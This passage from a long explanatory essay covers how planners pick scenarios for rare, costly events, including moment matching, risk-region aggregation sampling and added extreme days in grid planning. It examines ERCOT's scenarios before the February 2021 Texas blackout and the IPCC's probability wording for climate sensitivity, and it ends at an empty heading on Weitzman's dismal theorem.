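Moment matching works perfectly for the river town. Every distribution satisfies Pearson's inequality, K ≥ S² + 1, and Contreras notes that the two sides are equal only for a distribution with exactly two outcomes. The town's flood costs have a skewness (S) of 9.85 and a kurtosis (K) of 98.01, which equals S² + 1. Any set that matches all four moments must therefore have a 99 per cent chance of a 1 million dollar season and a 1 per cent chance of a 500 million dollar one. As with clustering, this depends on the 990 ordinary seasons being identical and on the planner using costs rather than river heights.

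Moment matching does not necessarily shrink the tail for share returns either. Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2018), in *Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures*, built matched sets from the monthly returns of large British companies between 2007 and 2015. To explain one of their results, they suggested that such sets generally have heavier tails than the corresponding normal distribution, though they did not measure this separately. The explanation is plausible because share returns usually have a kurtosis above the normal distribution's 3, and the method reproduces the kurtosis the planner specifies. Replacing a matched set with a normal distribution could therefore make the tail thinner.

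The same researchers were also concerned that most standard methods spread scenarios over the whole distribution, leaving only a few in the tail. Estimates of expected shortfall therefore vary widely from one set to the next unless the sets are very large. With 41 equally likely scenarios, for example, the worst 5 per cent amounts to about two of them.

Moment matching has also beaten scenario reduction in a direct test. In *Scenario Tree Generation and Multi-Asset Financial Optimization Problems*, Geyer, Hanke and Weissensteiner (2013) tested both methods on an investment problem whose known solution was to put a third of the money into each of three identical, uncorrelated assets. They ran each method 1,000 times with 36 scenarios and discarded any set that allowed a riskless profit. With moment matching, the share invested in the first asset was almost exactly a third every time. With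 scenario reduction, it averaged about a third but had a standard deviation of around 0.6, and in one setting more than two thirds of the runs produced a portfolio that bet against at least one of the assets. Moment matching was still better when returns were correlated, skewed or heavy-tailed.

This is good evidence for ordinary investment problems, in which the average result depends mostly on the low moments that the method matches, but weaker evidence for problems in which one rare event decides the outcome. Geyer and colleagues acknowledge that no general theorem guarantees a good decision, and that users of the method essentially "hope" that similar moments will lead to similar results. *An empirical analysis of scenario generation methods for stochastic optimization* (2015) compared moment matching with several alternatives on an ordering problem with many products, using both average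 cost and expected shortfall. Voronoi cell sampling, one of the alternatives, had the lowest errors and did particularly well on heavy-tailed distributions.

Planners can also add a target for the tail, since the original method accepts any statistic. The probability of exceeding 3 would have distinguished the uniform distribution from the one that reaches 3.5. But to choose that target, someone has to know that the levee breaks at a height of 3. Høyland and Wallace argued in 2001 that the statistics worth matching depend on the problem.

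## Choosing scenarios by the losses they cause

A planner who already knows the possible decisions, and the loss each would cause in each future, can choose scenarios by their effect on the decision instead of by how closely they match the original distribution. Researchers call this approach *problem-driven*.

One version measures how far apart two scenarios are by the cost of preparing for the wrong one. Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation*, define the distance between scenarios a and b as

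d(a, b) = [ F(z(a), b) − F(z(b), b) ] + [ F(z(b), a) − F(z(a), a) ]

where z(a) is the best decision if a is certain to occur, and F(z(a), b) is the cost of that decision if b occurs. Suppose the river town can reinforce its levee for 20 million dollars, which always prevents a break and leaves the ordinary damage of 1 million. In a season with dangerous water, a town that skipped the work pays 500 million and a town that did it pays 21 million, a difference of 479 million. Before an ordinary season, the work wastes 20 million. The two seasons are therefore 499 million apart, even if the river stands only slightly higher in one than in the other. Two seasons in which the levee would hold anyway are at distance zero, however much their water levels differ, because the same decision is best for both.

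Zhuang and colleagues group scenarios so that the total distance within groups, weighted by probability, is small. In a test on scheduling a local power network over 24 hours, the decision based on the short list cost within 0.1 per cent of the best one. The method has to try every scenario's best decision in every other scenario. For 1,000 seasons that takes a million small calculations, which computers can run in parallel. Because it weights distances by probability, the method suits planners who care about average cost, but it can still drop a disaster that is rare enough.

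### The futures that can reach the worst 5 per cent

Fairbrother and colleagues developed a method for planners who want a low expected shortfall. For a single decision, only the futures whose loss reaches the quantile at some level β, such as 95 per cent, affect that figure. Different decisions have different bad futures, so the planner has to keep the bad futures of all of them. Together these form the *risk region*, the set of futures that fall in the worst share of losses for at least one available decision:

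R = { ξ : f(x, ξ) ≥ qₓ for at least one available decision x }

Here ξ is a future, f(x, ξ) is the loss from decision x in that future, and qₓ is the β-quantile of the loss under x.

A future outside the risk region causes a loss below the quantile whichever decision the planner takes. If the forecaster moves its probability to another future outside the region, the total probability below the quantile stays the same under every decision, and so do the quantile and the losses above it. The forecaster can therefore merge everything outside the region into a single scenario without changing the expected shortfall of any available decision.

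The merged scenario must lie outside the risk region. It always does if it is the average of the merged futures and the loss is convex in the outcome. For each decision, the futures with a loss below some threshold then form a convex set, so any average of its members is also a member. The area outside the risk region is the overlap of these sets, so it also contains the average of the merged futures. For continuous distributions, the risk region must also contain some probability just below each quantile, because otherwise the merged scenario could become the new quantile.

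As with cluster means, merging preserves the average loss only if the loss is linear. For planners who also need the average, Fairbrother and colleagues suggest representing outcomes outside the region with several scenarios, chosen for example by k-means. Clustering is then applied only to those outcomes, where it does little harm.

### Aggregation sampling with two flood projects

Suppose the town can afford only one of two projects. Its losses will depend only on how much rain falls on the streets if it raises the levee, and only on the height of the river if it enlarges the storm drains. Rainfall and river height are independent and normally distributed, and higher values are always worse.

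With a raised levee, the worst 5 per cent of seasons are those with rainfall more than 1.645 standard deviations above average. With larger drains, they are those with the river more than 1.645 standard deviations above average. The risk region contains every season in which rainfall, the river or both exceed that threshold. Its probability is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent.

Fairbrother and colleagues call their algorithm *aggregation sampling*. If the forecaster wants 20 scenarios from the risk region, it works like this:

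1. Draw a season from the model.
2. If the season lies in the risk region, keep it. Otherwise, add it to a running average and count it.
3. Stop when there are 20 kept seasons.
4. If this took N draws, give each kept season a probability of 1/N and the average season the remaining (N − 20)/N.

Keeping 20 seasons takes an average of 20/0.0975, or about 205, draws. Each kept season has a probability of about 0.5 per cent. The average season has a probability of about 90 per cent, with slightly less rain and a slightly lower river than usual. For each project, about ten of the 21 scenarios fall in the worst 5 per cent, compared with about one in a plain random sample of 21 seasons.

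### Tests on share portfolios

Fairbrother and colleagues tested the method on the monthly returns of large British companies. For each portfolio size they drew five random sets of companies and fitted several distributions to their returns. They then measured what percentage of scenarios lay outside the risk region, for an investor who cannot bet against a share:

| Number of shares | Normal returns, worst 5 per cent | Normal returns, worst 1 per cent | Heavy-tailed returns, worst 5 per cent | Heavy-tailed returns, worst 1 per cent |
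|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74–77 | 92–93 | 78–81 | 95–96 |
| 10 | 51–62 | 78–85 | 62–71 | 90–92 |
| 20 | 33–42 | 65–73 | 46–57 | 84–87 |
| 30 | 25–29 | 56–60 | 42–47 | 81–82 |

The forecaster can merge fewer futures as the number of shares grows, because every new share makes new portfolios possible, each with its own bad futures. The method works best for extreme tails and heavy-tailed returns, which are also the cases where ordinary sampling works worst.

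In the main test, they generated 50 scenario sets by plain random sampling and 50 by aggregation sampling, with equal numbers of scenarios. They found the portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall in each set, then measured how far its true expected shortfall exceeded the lowest possible. The average excess with plain sampling was 1.6 to 6.5 times as large as with aggregation sampling, depending on the portfolio size and distribution.

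Most of this gain probably comes from the extra draws. If the forecaster can merge 75 per cent of scenarios, a list of a given length represents four times as many draws. For five shares with normal returns, about 75 per cent of scenarios were merged, and aggregation sampling reduced the excess by a factor of 2.7 to 5.2, roughly what one would expect from four times as many random scenarios.

A planner needs a quick way to check whether a scenario lies in the risk region, but most problems have no exact formula for it. For skewed returns, Fairbrother and colleagues used the region of a similar distribution that has one. They proved that, under mild conditions, a region that misses part of a decision's tail can lower that decision's calculated expected shortfall but never raise it, so mistakes in drawing the region can make decisions look safer than they are. In a harder test with 50 shares,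 they checked the final portfolios against 100,000 fresh scenarios, a sensible precaution when the region is approximate.

### Extreme days in power planning

Electricity planners who look for the cheapest system that can serve a few representative days can rarely write down a risk region. But they can test a proposed system on every day of the year and see which days it fails on.

Li, Conejo and colleagues (2021) did this for a five-year plan of the Texas grid in *On representative day selection for capacity expansion planning of power systems*. They reduced 365 days of demand, wind and sunshine to 5, 10 or 15 representative days, using several versions of clustering. Each resulting system failed to meet demand on between 12 and 98 of the 365 days. They then added the worst failing day as an extra scenario with a weight of one day, planned again, and repeated this until no day failed.

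Li and colleagues tried two rules for picking the worst day. One picks the day with the highest cost of load shedding (cutting off customers when supply falls short). The other picks the failing day that would be the most expensive to build for and serve on its own. The first rule needed one to four extra days, and the second needed three to six. In the case they describe in most detail, adding three days raised total investment by 2.7 per cent. Spending on thermal power stations rose by 346 million dollars, spending on renewables fell by 212 million, and the number of new transmission lines went from 15 to 16.

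Teichgraeber, Küpper and Brandt, in *Designing reliable future energy systems by iteratively including extreme periods*, used a similar procedure on models of Germany and California, with 15 separate years of data in all. Under a strict carbon limit, systems planned on five clustered days left between 1.9 and 13.5 per cent of the year's electricity demand unserved. The researchers repeatedly added the day with the most unserved demand until all demand was met, which required adding between one and six days. For Germany in 2016, one added day reduced unserved demand from 3.3 to 0.2 per cent, and four reduced it to zero. The reliable systems cost on average 6.8 per cent more in Germany and 8.3 per cent more in California.

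Planners who add extreme days by hand usually choose those with the highest demand, the least wind or the least sun. Teichgraeber and colleagues found that adding these days still left between 0.0003 and 3.3 per cent of demand unserved in the systems they studied. All but one of the systems missed a common reliability standard of around 0.001 per cent. A day with fairly high demand, little wind and weak sun can be harder to serve than a day that is extreme in only one respect. Li and colleagues had a similar result in Texas, where their rules sometimes picked the day of peak demand but never the day with the steepest ramp.

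An extra day need not distort the rest of the plan, because it can be given little or no weight. Teichgraeber and colleagues tried weights of one day and zero, and found neither clearly better. With zero weight, the system must still be able to meet demand on that day, but that day's running cost is left out of the total.

Planners can also invent the extreme days. Novosel's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Impact of Considering Artificial Worst-Case Scenarios Within Clustering Algorithms*, added artificial worst-case periods to three clustering methods. Novosel judged each method by relative regret, which measures how far its investment decisions fall short of those based on the full data. A version of k-means with artificial worst cases came close to the full-data decisions with far fewer representative periods than the standard methods needed. This approach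 avoids the repeated planning, but an invented day may combine conditions that never occur together, and planners would then pay for capacity that no real day requires.

### Keeping the probabilities right

A historical day has an obvious weight, since it happened once in 365 days. A computer model that generates new scenarios can produce as many disasters as the forecaster asks for, so the forecaster needs another way to keep their probabilities right. Brenner and Amin (2026), in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, use *importance weights*. They first fit a probability model to past records, and this model can generate combinations of events that the records do not contain. Their method then repeats four steps:

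1. Find the best decision for the current list of scenarios.
2. Draw a large sample from the model and calculate the loss Q that this decision brings in each scenario.
3. Draw new scenarios in a way that favours the costly ones, for example by picking from the sample with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ). A smaller λ favours them more strongly.
4. Give each new scenario its importance weight and add it to the list.

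The weight is the scenario's probability under the model divided by its probability of being drawn. In the town's original forecast, 1 per cent of seasons cost 500 million and the rest cost 1 million. Suppose the forecaster samples so that half of the draws are disasters. Each disaster then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each ordinary season has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. With ten draws of each kind, the weighted average cost is

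(10 × 0.02 × 500 + 10 × 1.98 × 1) / 20 = 5.99 million

This is the true mean. Without the weights, the average would be 250.5 million, and the town might spend far too much on its levee. The weights let the forecaster study ten different disasters in detail without overstating the chance of one. The estimate still varies with which scenarios are drawn. Brenner and Amin also rescale the weights to add up to one, and they acknowledge that this introduces some bias.

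Brenner and Amin then deliberately add some pessimism, because the fitted model may be wrong. They look for the decision that does best under the most harmful set of probabilities P that stays close to the model's probabilities Q. Closeness here means a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ ρ

With a limit ρ of 0.05, the town's 1 per cent chance of disaster could rise to at most about 5.5 per cent. The planner chooses how much to exaggerate and can tell the overseer the figure. If the model gives an event zero probability, that probability stays at zero for any ρ.

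They tested this on an ordering problem with several products and on planning a power system with 20 zones. When records were scarce and the model had captured how the uncertain quantities move together, their method lowered costs under changed conditions and left them about the same under ordinary ones. The advantage faded as the records grew longer or as conditions changed in ways the model had not learned.

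### What the forecaster must know in advance

A problem-driven list is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of the decisions and losses. Suppose the council tells its forecaster that it will raise the levee. The risk region then contains only the seasons with extreme rain, and the forecaster merges the other 95 per cent into one scenario with an average river. This list is exact for the levee, but the council later considers the larger drains and reuses it. In the true worst 5 per cent of seasons for the drains, the river stands on average 2.06 standard deviations above normal. On the list, the average is only about 0.4, because the forecaster merged nearly all the high-river seasons into the average-river scenario. The list therefore makes the drains look far safer than they are.

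The German power plans had a related problem. With five clustered days and the strict carbon limit, the 2016 system emitted almost twice as much carbon as planned when Teichgraeber and colleagues ran it through the whole year. Adding extreme days removed the unserved demand but increased the excess emissions, because gas-fired stations supplied the missing electricity. Choosing extreme days by unserved demand, as the researchers did, gives no protection against missing the carbon target. Zhuang and colleagues also warn that what counts as a worst case differs between everyday scheduling and planning for resilience, and is often hard to define.

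A forecaster can guard against this by including more decisions, but the list then grows. If a town faces ten independent hazards and could choose among projects that each leave it exposed to one of them, the risk region for the worst 5 per cent covers about 40 per cent of all futures. With 30 hazards it covers about 79 per cent, and merging the remaining futures saves little.

Fairbrother and colleagues also offer a cautious region for forecasters who know only that the loss rises whenever all the inputs rise. A season lies outside this region if another season has more than a 5 per cent chance of being worse on every input. With rain and river height as inputs, the forecaster could merge 80 per cent of seasons, compared with 90 per cent for the exact region, and could use the same list for any project whose losses rise in this way. But the merged share would fall to about 18 per cent with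 five independent inputs and about 0.1 per cent with ten. The forecaster must also be right about which direction is harmful. If the region treats more rain as worse, a reservoir manager who fears drought would find the driest seasons merged into the average.

As Brenner and Amin point out, methods that select from a fixed set of scenarios also cannot select an event that is missing from the set. Li and colleagues took their extreme days from a single year of Texas data, and if their day numbers count from 1 January, all of them fell between late June and early September. Their rules correctly found the hardest days of that year, but the Texas blackout of 2021 came in February. A generator like Brenner and Amin's could produce a winter day colder than any on record, but only if the model fitted to those records gave such a day some probability.

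## The Texas grid's winter scenarios before the 2021 blackout

Planners also write scenarios by hand. Before each winter, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the power grid for most of the state, used to publish a short assessment of whether supply would cover demand. Its assessment for the winter of 2020–21 had four scenarios, and customers kept their power in all of them. In February 2021, a freeze left more than 4.5 million Texans without electricity.

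### The four scenarios

ERCOT (2020) expected to have 82,513 megawatts (MW) of supply at the winter peak. Its main forecast, based on average winter weather from 2004 to 2018, put peak demand at 57,699 MW. A higher forecast, based on the weather of winter 2011, put it at 67,208 MW. ERCOT then subtracted outages at thermal power stations, which mostly run on gas, coal or nuclear fuel, from supply. In one scenario it also assumed very little wind.

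| Scenario (MW) | Demand | Thermal outages | Lost wind output | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected peak | 57,699 | 8,616 | 0 | 16,198 |
| Expected peak, low wind | 57,699 | 8,616 | 5,279 | 10,919 |
| Extreme peak, typical outages | 67,208 | 9,413 | 0 | 5,892 |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages | 67,208 | 13,953 | 0 | 1,352 |

ERCOT treated a reserve below 2,300 MW as a sign that it might have to declare an energy emergency, so the last scenario met ERCOT's own standard for a potential emergency. The summary on the first page omitted this and quoted ERCOT's manager of resource adequacy, who said the staff had studied risks "under both normal and extreme conditions" and believed there was enough generation.

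For these four scenarios, that conclusion was defensible. In an emergency, ERCOT can first call on customers who have agreed to reduce their use. The official inquiry into the blackout, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), lists 2,764 MW of such help for that winter. (FERC is the US federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids.)

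ERCOT's list of scenarios contained no blackout because ERCOT never combined the extreme peak and extreme outages with low wind. Any reader could have done so by subtracting the 5,279 MW lost to low wind from the 1,352 MW of remaining reserves. This gives a shortage of 3,927 MW, which FERC and NERC report in a footnote. Even after 2,764 MW of voluntary reductions, the grid would have been 1,163 MW short, and ERCOT would have had to disconnect customers.

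The "extreme" values were also fairly mild. According to FERC and NERC, demand had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the 67,208 MW peak. ERCOT based its outage estimate on the 95th percentile of weekday winter mornings between 2017 and 2020, then added some fuel shortages seen in a cold spell in January 2018. ERCOT had cut off customers during the freeze of February 2011, but not in any of those three winters. The worst scenario therefore combined the demand of a severe freeze with the outages of milder winters.

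ERCOT noted at the end of the document that it did not intend to indicate how likely any scenario was. NERC's winter report shortened the Texas forecast further, to a reserve margin of 49.8 per cent against a reference level of 13.8 per cent. A policymaker who saw only those two numbers would have thought Texas had plenty of power to spare.

MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, included a scenario that combined high demand with the worst outages of the previous five years, and projected a shortage of 5,591 MW. Its headline conclusion was still that it would probably have enough supply for the winter.

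### What happened in February

ERCOT ordered the first power cuts at 1.20 a.m. on 15 February. The grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, then dropped below the level at which power stations may disconnect to protect their equipment, and stayed there for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of further capacity could have shut down, possibly blacking out the whole grid. ERCOT prevented this by disconnecting more customers.

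The cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. Over two of those days, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable. Some people had no power for four days in freezing weather. Using a July 2021 count, FERC and NERC report that at least 210 people died, and they connect most of the deaths to the power cuts. Causes of death included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

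King, Rhodes and colleagues (2021), in *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts*, set ERCOT's assessment beside the hour with the largest shortage, 9 a.m. on 16 February:

| MW | ERCOT's worst scenario | 16 February, 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 67,208 | 76,819 |
| Forced thermal outages | 9,879 | about 26,280 |
| Thermal maintenance outages | 4,074 | about 4,930 |
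| Lost wind output | 0 | 2,830 |
| Reserve left | 1,352 | −28,345 |

The demand figure is an estimate of what customers would have used without cuts or other measures to reduce demand. That is probably one reason the shortage is larger than the 20,000 MW of ordered cuts.

Forced outages at thermal stations account for about 55 per cent of the gap between the scenario and the real event, higher demand for about 32 per cent, and wind for only about 10 per cent. The grid lost roughly half as much wind output as ERCOT had assumed in its low-wind scenario, so even the combination ERCOT left out would have shown the wrong main danger.

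### One cause behind several failures

Cold weather made all of these problems worse at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several things that a plan treats as separate.

Cold weather raises demand for heating and also freezes power stations. Across Texas and the neighbouring states hit by the storm, freezing caused 44.2 per cent of the generating failures and fuel problems caused 31.4 per cent, according to FERC and NERC. Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas, because wells and processing plants froze too. At its lowest, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. Homes also needed gas for heating, and many power stations had contracts that did not guarantee delivery.

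The blackouts then worsened the gas shortage. FERC (2021) attributes 21.5 per cent of the fall in gas production to power losses at gas facilities, whether from ordered cuts or storm damage. King and colleagues found that 67 sites in the power stations' fuel supply chain had joined a scheme that would cut their power in an emergency. But the shortage began before the blackouts, since suppliers had started cutting deliveries to some power stations days earlier.

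ERCOT's assessment included a small part of this link. In the extreme-peak scenarios, it added 797 MW to typical forced outages to account for fuel shortages in north Texas.

An invented example shows how much such links matter. Suppose a severe statewide freeze occurs in 2 per cent of winters. In a winter with a freeze, there is an 80 per cent chance each of record demand, mass plant failures and a gas shortage. In any other winter, each has a 2 per cent chance. Apart from the freeze, nothing connects them. The overall probability of each problem is then

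0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0356

A planner who treats the three as independent would multiply this number by itself twice and get 0.000045, or about 1 winter in 22,000. The correct probability of all three together is

0.02 × 0.8³ + 0.98 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.0102

or about 1 winter in 98. Assuming independence makes the triple failure look more than 200 times rarer than it is.

A short record adds to the error, because three winters have a 94 per cent chance of containing no freeze. A planner with data only from winters without a freeze would estimate the probability of each problem at about 2 per cent and of all three together at 1 in 125,000.

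ERCOT drew its outage figures from three winters without a comparable freeze, and it left out low wind when it combined the other two dangers. It did not multiply any probabilities, but both choices hide a common cause in the same way that multiplying would.

### How much was missing from the model

Combining all the assessment's adverse factors produces a shortage of 3,927 MW, about 14 per cent of the 28,345 MW shortage on 16 February. By this estimate, most of the tail was missing from the model itself, since the other 86 per cent was beyond anything ERCOT had calculated.

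The presentation still mattered, because the missing 14 per cent was the difference between a winter with no blackout and one with a blackout. In May 2021, Warren Lasher, ERCOT's senior director of system planning, admitted to reporters that ERCOT had "failed to communicate what the potential risks were" (Utility Dive, 2021). That is fair, since the front page left out the low reserve and readers had to work out the combination for themselves. But it understates the problem, because ERCOT had never calculated a shortage of 28,000 MW and so could not have communicated it.

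Some power companies had also ignored earlier warnings. FERC and NERC had recommended winter preparations after previous freezes, and annual workshops repeated the advice. In February 2021, 26 generating units on the ERCOT grid still had no winter plan. Planners could not rely on what owners reported about their equipment either. Across the affected region, 81 per cent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design minimum.

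### Adding extreme scenarios

ERCOT (2021) added three extreme scenarios to its assessment for the following summer. All combined high demand, high outages and low wind, and two also included weak sunshine. The shortages remaining after emergency measures were 3,947, 8,072 and 14,584 MW. In a rough public estimate, ERCOT put the chance of these scenarios below 1 per cent and described February as about a one-in-100 event.

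In its next winter assessment, ERCOT (2021) again based its extreme peak demand on the weather of 2011, which now gave 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW less than the estimated demand in the February 2021 storm. It calculated outages from the three most recent winters but excluded 15 to 28 February 2021 because of the storm's "exceptional impact", so the data behind its worst case omitted the worst event on record.

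It also assumed that better winter protection would prevent more than 5,000 MW of outages. The most severe of its five extreme scenarios ended with a shortage of 4,373 MW after emergency measures. Without the assumed benefit of winter protection, the shortage would have been about 9,700 MW. The Texas Tribune's *Texas grid vulnerable to blackouts during severe winter weather* (2021) pointed out that the extreme scenarios assumed total outages of 10,000 to 19,000 MW, while actual outages averaged 34,000 MW over two days in February.

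Experts disagreed about whether ERCOT should have modelled a storm as extreme as February's. Andrew Dessler, an atmospheric scientist at Texas A&M University, told S&P Global (2021) that not doing so was a "huge mistake". Joshua Rhodes, who co-wrote the timeline of the blackout, saw no value in "planning around half of your power plants being offline", because no grid could get through that without blackouts.

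Rhodes is probably right that Texas should not build enough spare power stations for such a storm, but planners can use a scenario to find cheaper measures. FERC reported that protecting four types of component from ice and freezing could have reduced ERCOT's outages by 67 per cent. Planners who leave the storm out of their scenarios cannot estimate how much that protection is worth.

ERCOT also released the assessment late on the Friday before Thanksgiving week without alerting journalists, whom it usually briefed. The energy consultant Doug Lewin complained that Texans had been promised better communication.

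A year later, ERCOT (2022) included the 2021 weather in the average it used for its expected peak. That peak was 67,398 MW, slightly higher than the extreme peak of two years before. ERCOT's published scenarios now also included a disaster like the one in 2021, and local news covered the risk. MyRGV's *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable* (2022) reported that the grid would be at least 9,000 MW short in one extreme scenario. KERA News' *Extreme winter weather could still lead to blackouts* (2022) reported that a repeat of the February 2021 conditions would probably bring blackouts again.

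### Monthly probabilities

ERCOT has since moved to monthly outlooks based on a probability model, which simulates the month's highest-demand day 10,000 times with varying demand, wind, sunshine and outages. Thermal and wind outages share a cause in the model, since a more severe simulated storm disables more thermal stations and ices up more wind turbines. The model had assumed that winter protection prevents 85 per cent of weather-related outages at thermal stations however cold it gets. For December 2025, ERCOT adopted the more cautious assumption that this benefit shrinks as temperatures fall.

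ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2025) lists the hour ending at 8 a.m. as the riskiest of that December day, with a 1.81 per cent chance of an energy emergency alert and a 1.56 per cent chance of reserves so low that ERCOT might have to order blackouts. About 86 per cent of the simulated alerts were therefore severe enough to threaten blackouts, but a reader who sees only the chance of an "alert" could easily imagine something milder.

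The hourly figures also understate the risk for the day as a whole. The chance of at least one alert during the day is between 1.81 per cent, if all the alerts fell in the same simulated days, and about 7.6 per cent, the sum of the hourly chances, if they all fell in different days.

ERCOT calls any alert probability up to 10 per cent "low". In a separate part of the outlook, it estimates a 57 per cent chance of ordered blackouts if a severe winter storm coincides with demand of 85,000 MW, though it puts the chance of demand that high in the riskiest hour below 1 per cent.

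ERCOT publishes a shorter version for the public in its monthly newsletter. ERCOT (2025) reported a 1.4 per cent chance of an alert for January 2026, down from a peak of 8.51 per cent a year earlier. The earlier figure, about 1 in 12, would also count as low under the 10 per cent guideline. ERCOT (2026) again described the risk as low for March 2026, with a 1.64 per cent chance between 7 and 8 a.m.

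These numbers are a clear improvement on four scenarios with no probabilities. But an alert probability gives only the chance of crossing a threshold, so the same 1.64 per cent could describe an hour of voluntary savings or another 20,000 MW of cuts. Adding the expected shortfall would help readers tell these apart.

Such small probabilities are also hard to check against experience. In February 2025, demand peaked at 80,376 MW, according to Texas RE, the regional reliability body. This was about 2,500 MW above the outlook's typical estimate and 10,800 MW below its extreme one, and the grid kept sufficient reserves. The outlook's demand range seems to have been wide enough that day, but one ordinary winter peak is weak evidence about a 1-in-100 event.

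Demand has kept growing, and ERCOT (2026) reported a provisional peak of 74,603 MW in April 2026, about 14 per cent above the previous April record. A meteorologist quoted in *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell, 2026) said that ERCOT's December briefing puts the risk of an alert higher this winter than last because demand has grown. Texas has added many batteries since 2021, but several of the experts Trapnell interviewed regard a freeze lasting several days as the main test, because batteries run down. A table of separate hourly probabilities cannot show that risk, which depends on the whole sequence of hours.

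## Likely ranges and probability words in climate assessments

Climate scientists turn probabilities into words, as ERCOT did when it called alert risks "low", and they use a published scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are 195 governments, assesses climate research in cycles of five to seven years. Each of its three working groups writes a long report and a much shorter summary for policymakers, and the governments approve the summary line by line. The summaries reduce the research to ranges and probability words, and the most severe outcomes usually lie outside the ranges.

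### Calibrated words

The IPCC calls its vocabulary *calibrated language*, because each word stands for a fixed range of probabilities. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on the physical science in the sixth assessment, which Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) drafted, uses this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99 per cent |
| Very likely | At least 90 per cent |
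| Likely | At least 66 per cent |
| About as likely as not | Between 33 and 66 per cent |
| Unlikely | At most 33 per cent |
| Very unlikely | At most 10 per cent |
| Extremely unlikely | At most 5 per cent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1 per cent |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 30 per cent chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance are both "unlikely".

A second scale, from very low to very high *confidence*, expresses how solid the underlying knowledge is. The IPCC has its authors first judge the evidence and how far experts agree, then state a confidence level if they know enough, and give a probability only if they can quantify the uncertainty. Low confidence means that a finding is the best available but could easily change. It does not imply high confidence in the opposite finding, as *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) points out.

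Both scales apply to *climate sensitivity*, the eventual global warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. They have high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence in the upper end, where an error would do more harm.

A "very likely" range leaves up to 10 per cent of the probability outside it, and the term does not specify how much lies on each side. If exactly 10 per cent lies outside and is split evenly, the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, the top of the range, is 1 in 20.

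The fourth assessment, in 2007, gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C and added that substantially higher values "cannot be excluded". If "likely" means 66 per cent and the rest is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C is 17 per cent. Some of the experts involved thought such values very unlikely, while others thought the upper end too hard to estimate. They settled on "cannot be excluded", which gave policymakers neither a number nor any sign of the disagreement.

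### Sutton's objection to symmetric wording

The fifth assessment, in 2013, called a sensitivity below 1 °C "extremely unlikely" and one above 6 °C "very unlikely". Sutton (2018), a lead author of that assessment, objected in *ESD Ideas* to using the same kind of wording for both, and considered such terms "a clear steer that policymakers should largely ignore such possibilities". Ignoring an unlikely mild outcome does little harm, but an unlikely severe one may account for much of the risk if risk means likelihood multiplied by impact.

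Sutton also found that the 2013 summary gave little or no information about the effects of improbable events. For example, it gave the likelihood of a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north, but did not describe the consequences.

Sutton proposed that the IPCC choose a modest number of severe scenarios that are physically plausible, consistent with all the evidence and much more harmful than the likely range implies. The IPCC would assess each scenario's likelihood and, separately, its effects if it happened, and give a confidence level for each assessment.

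Using Sutton's format, assessors would still describe a climate sensitivity above 6 °C as very unlikely, with medium confidence. They would add, with high confidence, that such a value would very likely bring warming well above 2 °C by 2100 in all but the lowest of the emissions pathways then in use. Scientists can know the consequences of an event much better than its probability, and this format lets them report both.

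### How much expected damage lies above 5 °C

A worked example shows how unequal the two tails can be. Suppose climate sensitivity S is lognormally distributed (its logarithm follows a normal distribution), with a 5 per cent chance of falling below 2 °C and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 5 °C. The median is then 3.2 °C, and the middle 66 per cent runs from 2.4 to 4.1 °C, close to the IPCC's likely range. The IPCC has also drawn a schematic curve for these ranges, and it labels everything outside the very likely range a low-likelihood outcome.

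Now suppose that, for a given emissions pathway, damage grows with the nth power of S. For a lognormal distribution, the share of expected damage that comes from sensitivities above the 95 per cent quantile is

share = Φ(nσ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of ln S, here 0.279. The share from below the 5 per cent quantile is Φ(−nσ − 1.645).

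| Damage proportional to | Share from below 2 °C | Share from above 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2.7 per cent | 9 per cent |
| S² | 1.4 per cent | 14 per cent |
| S⁴ | 0.3 per cent | 30 per cent |
| S⁶ | 0.05 per cent | 51 per cent |

If damage rises with the fourth power of climate sensitivity, a sensitivity of 6 °C does 16 times as much damage as one of 3 °C. The tails above and below the very likely range are equally probable, but the upper tail contributes about 100 times as much to the expected damage. A planner who considers only the very likely range leaves out 30 per cent of the expected damage, nearly all of it from the upper tail. Planning only for the best estimate of 3 °C leaves out even more, because the expected damage is 2.3 times the damage at that sensitivity.

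These shares depend on the exponent, which nobody knows well, and on the upper end of the range, in which the IPCC has only medium confidence. "Very unlikely" covers both a 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 5 °C. If the chance is 10 per cent instead of 5, with the same median and type of distribution, the share above 5 °C rises from 30 to 56 per cent.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

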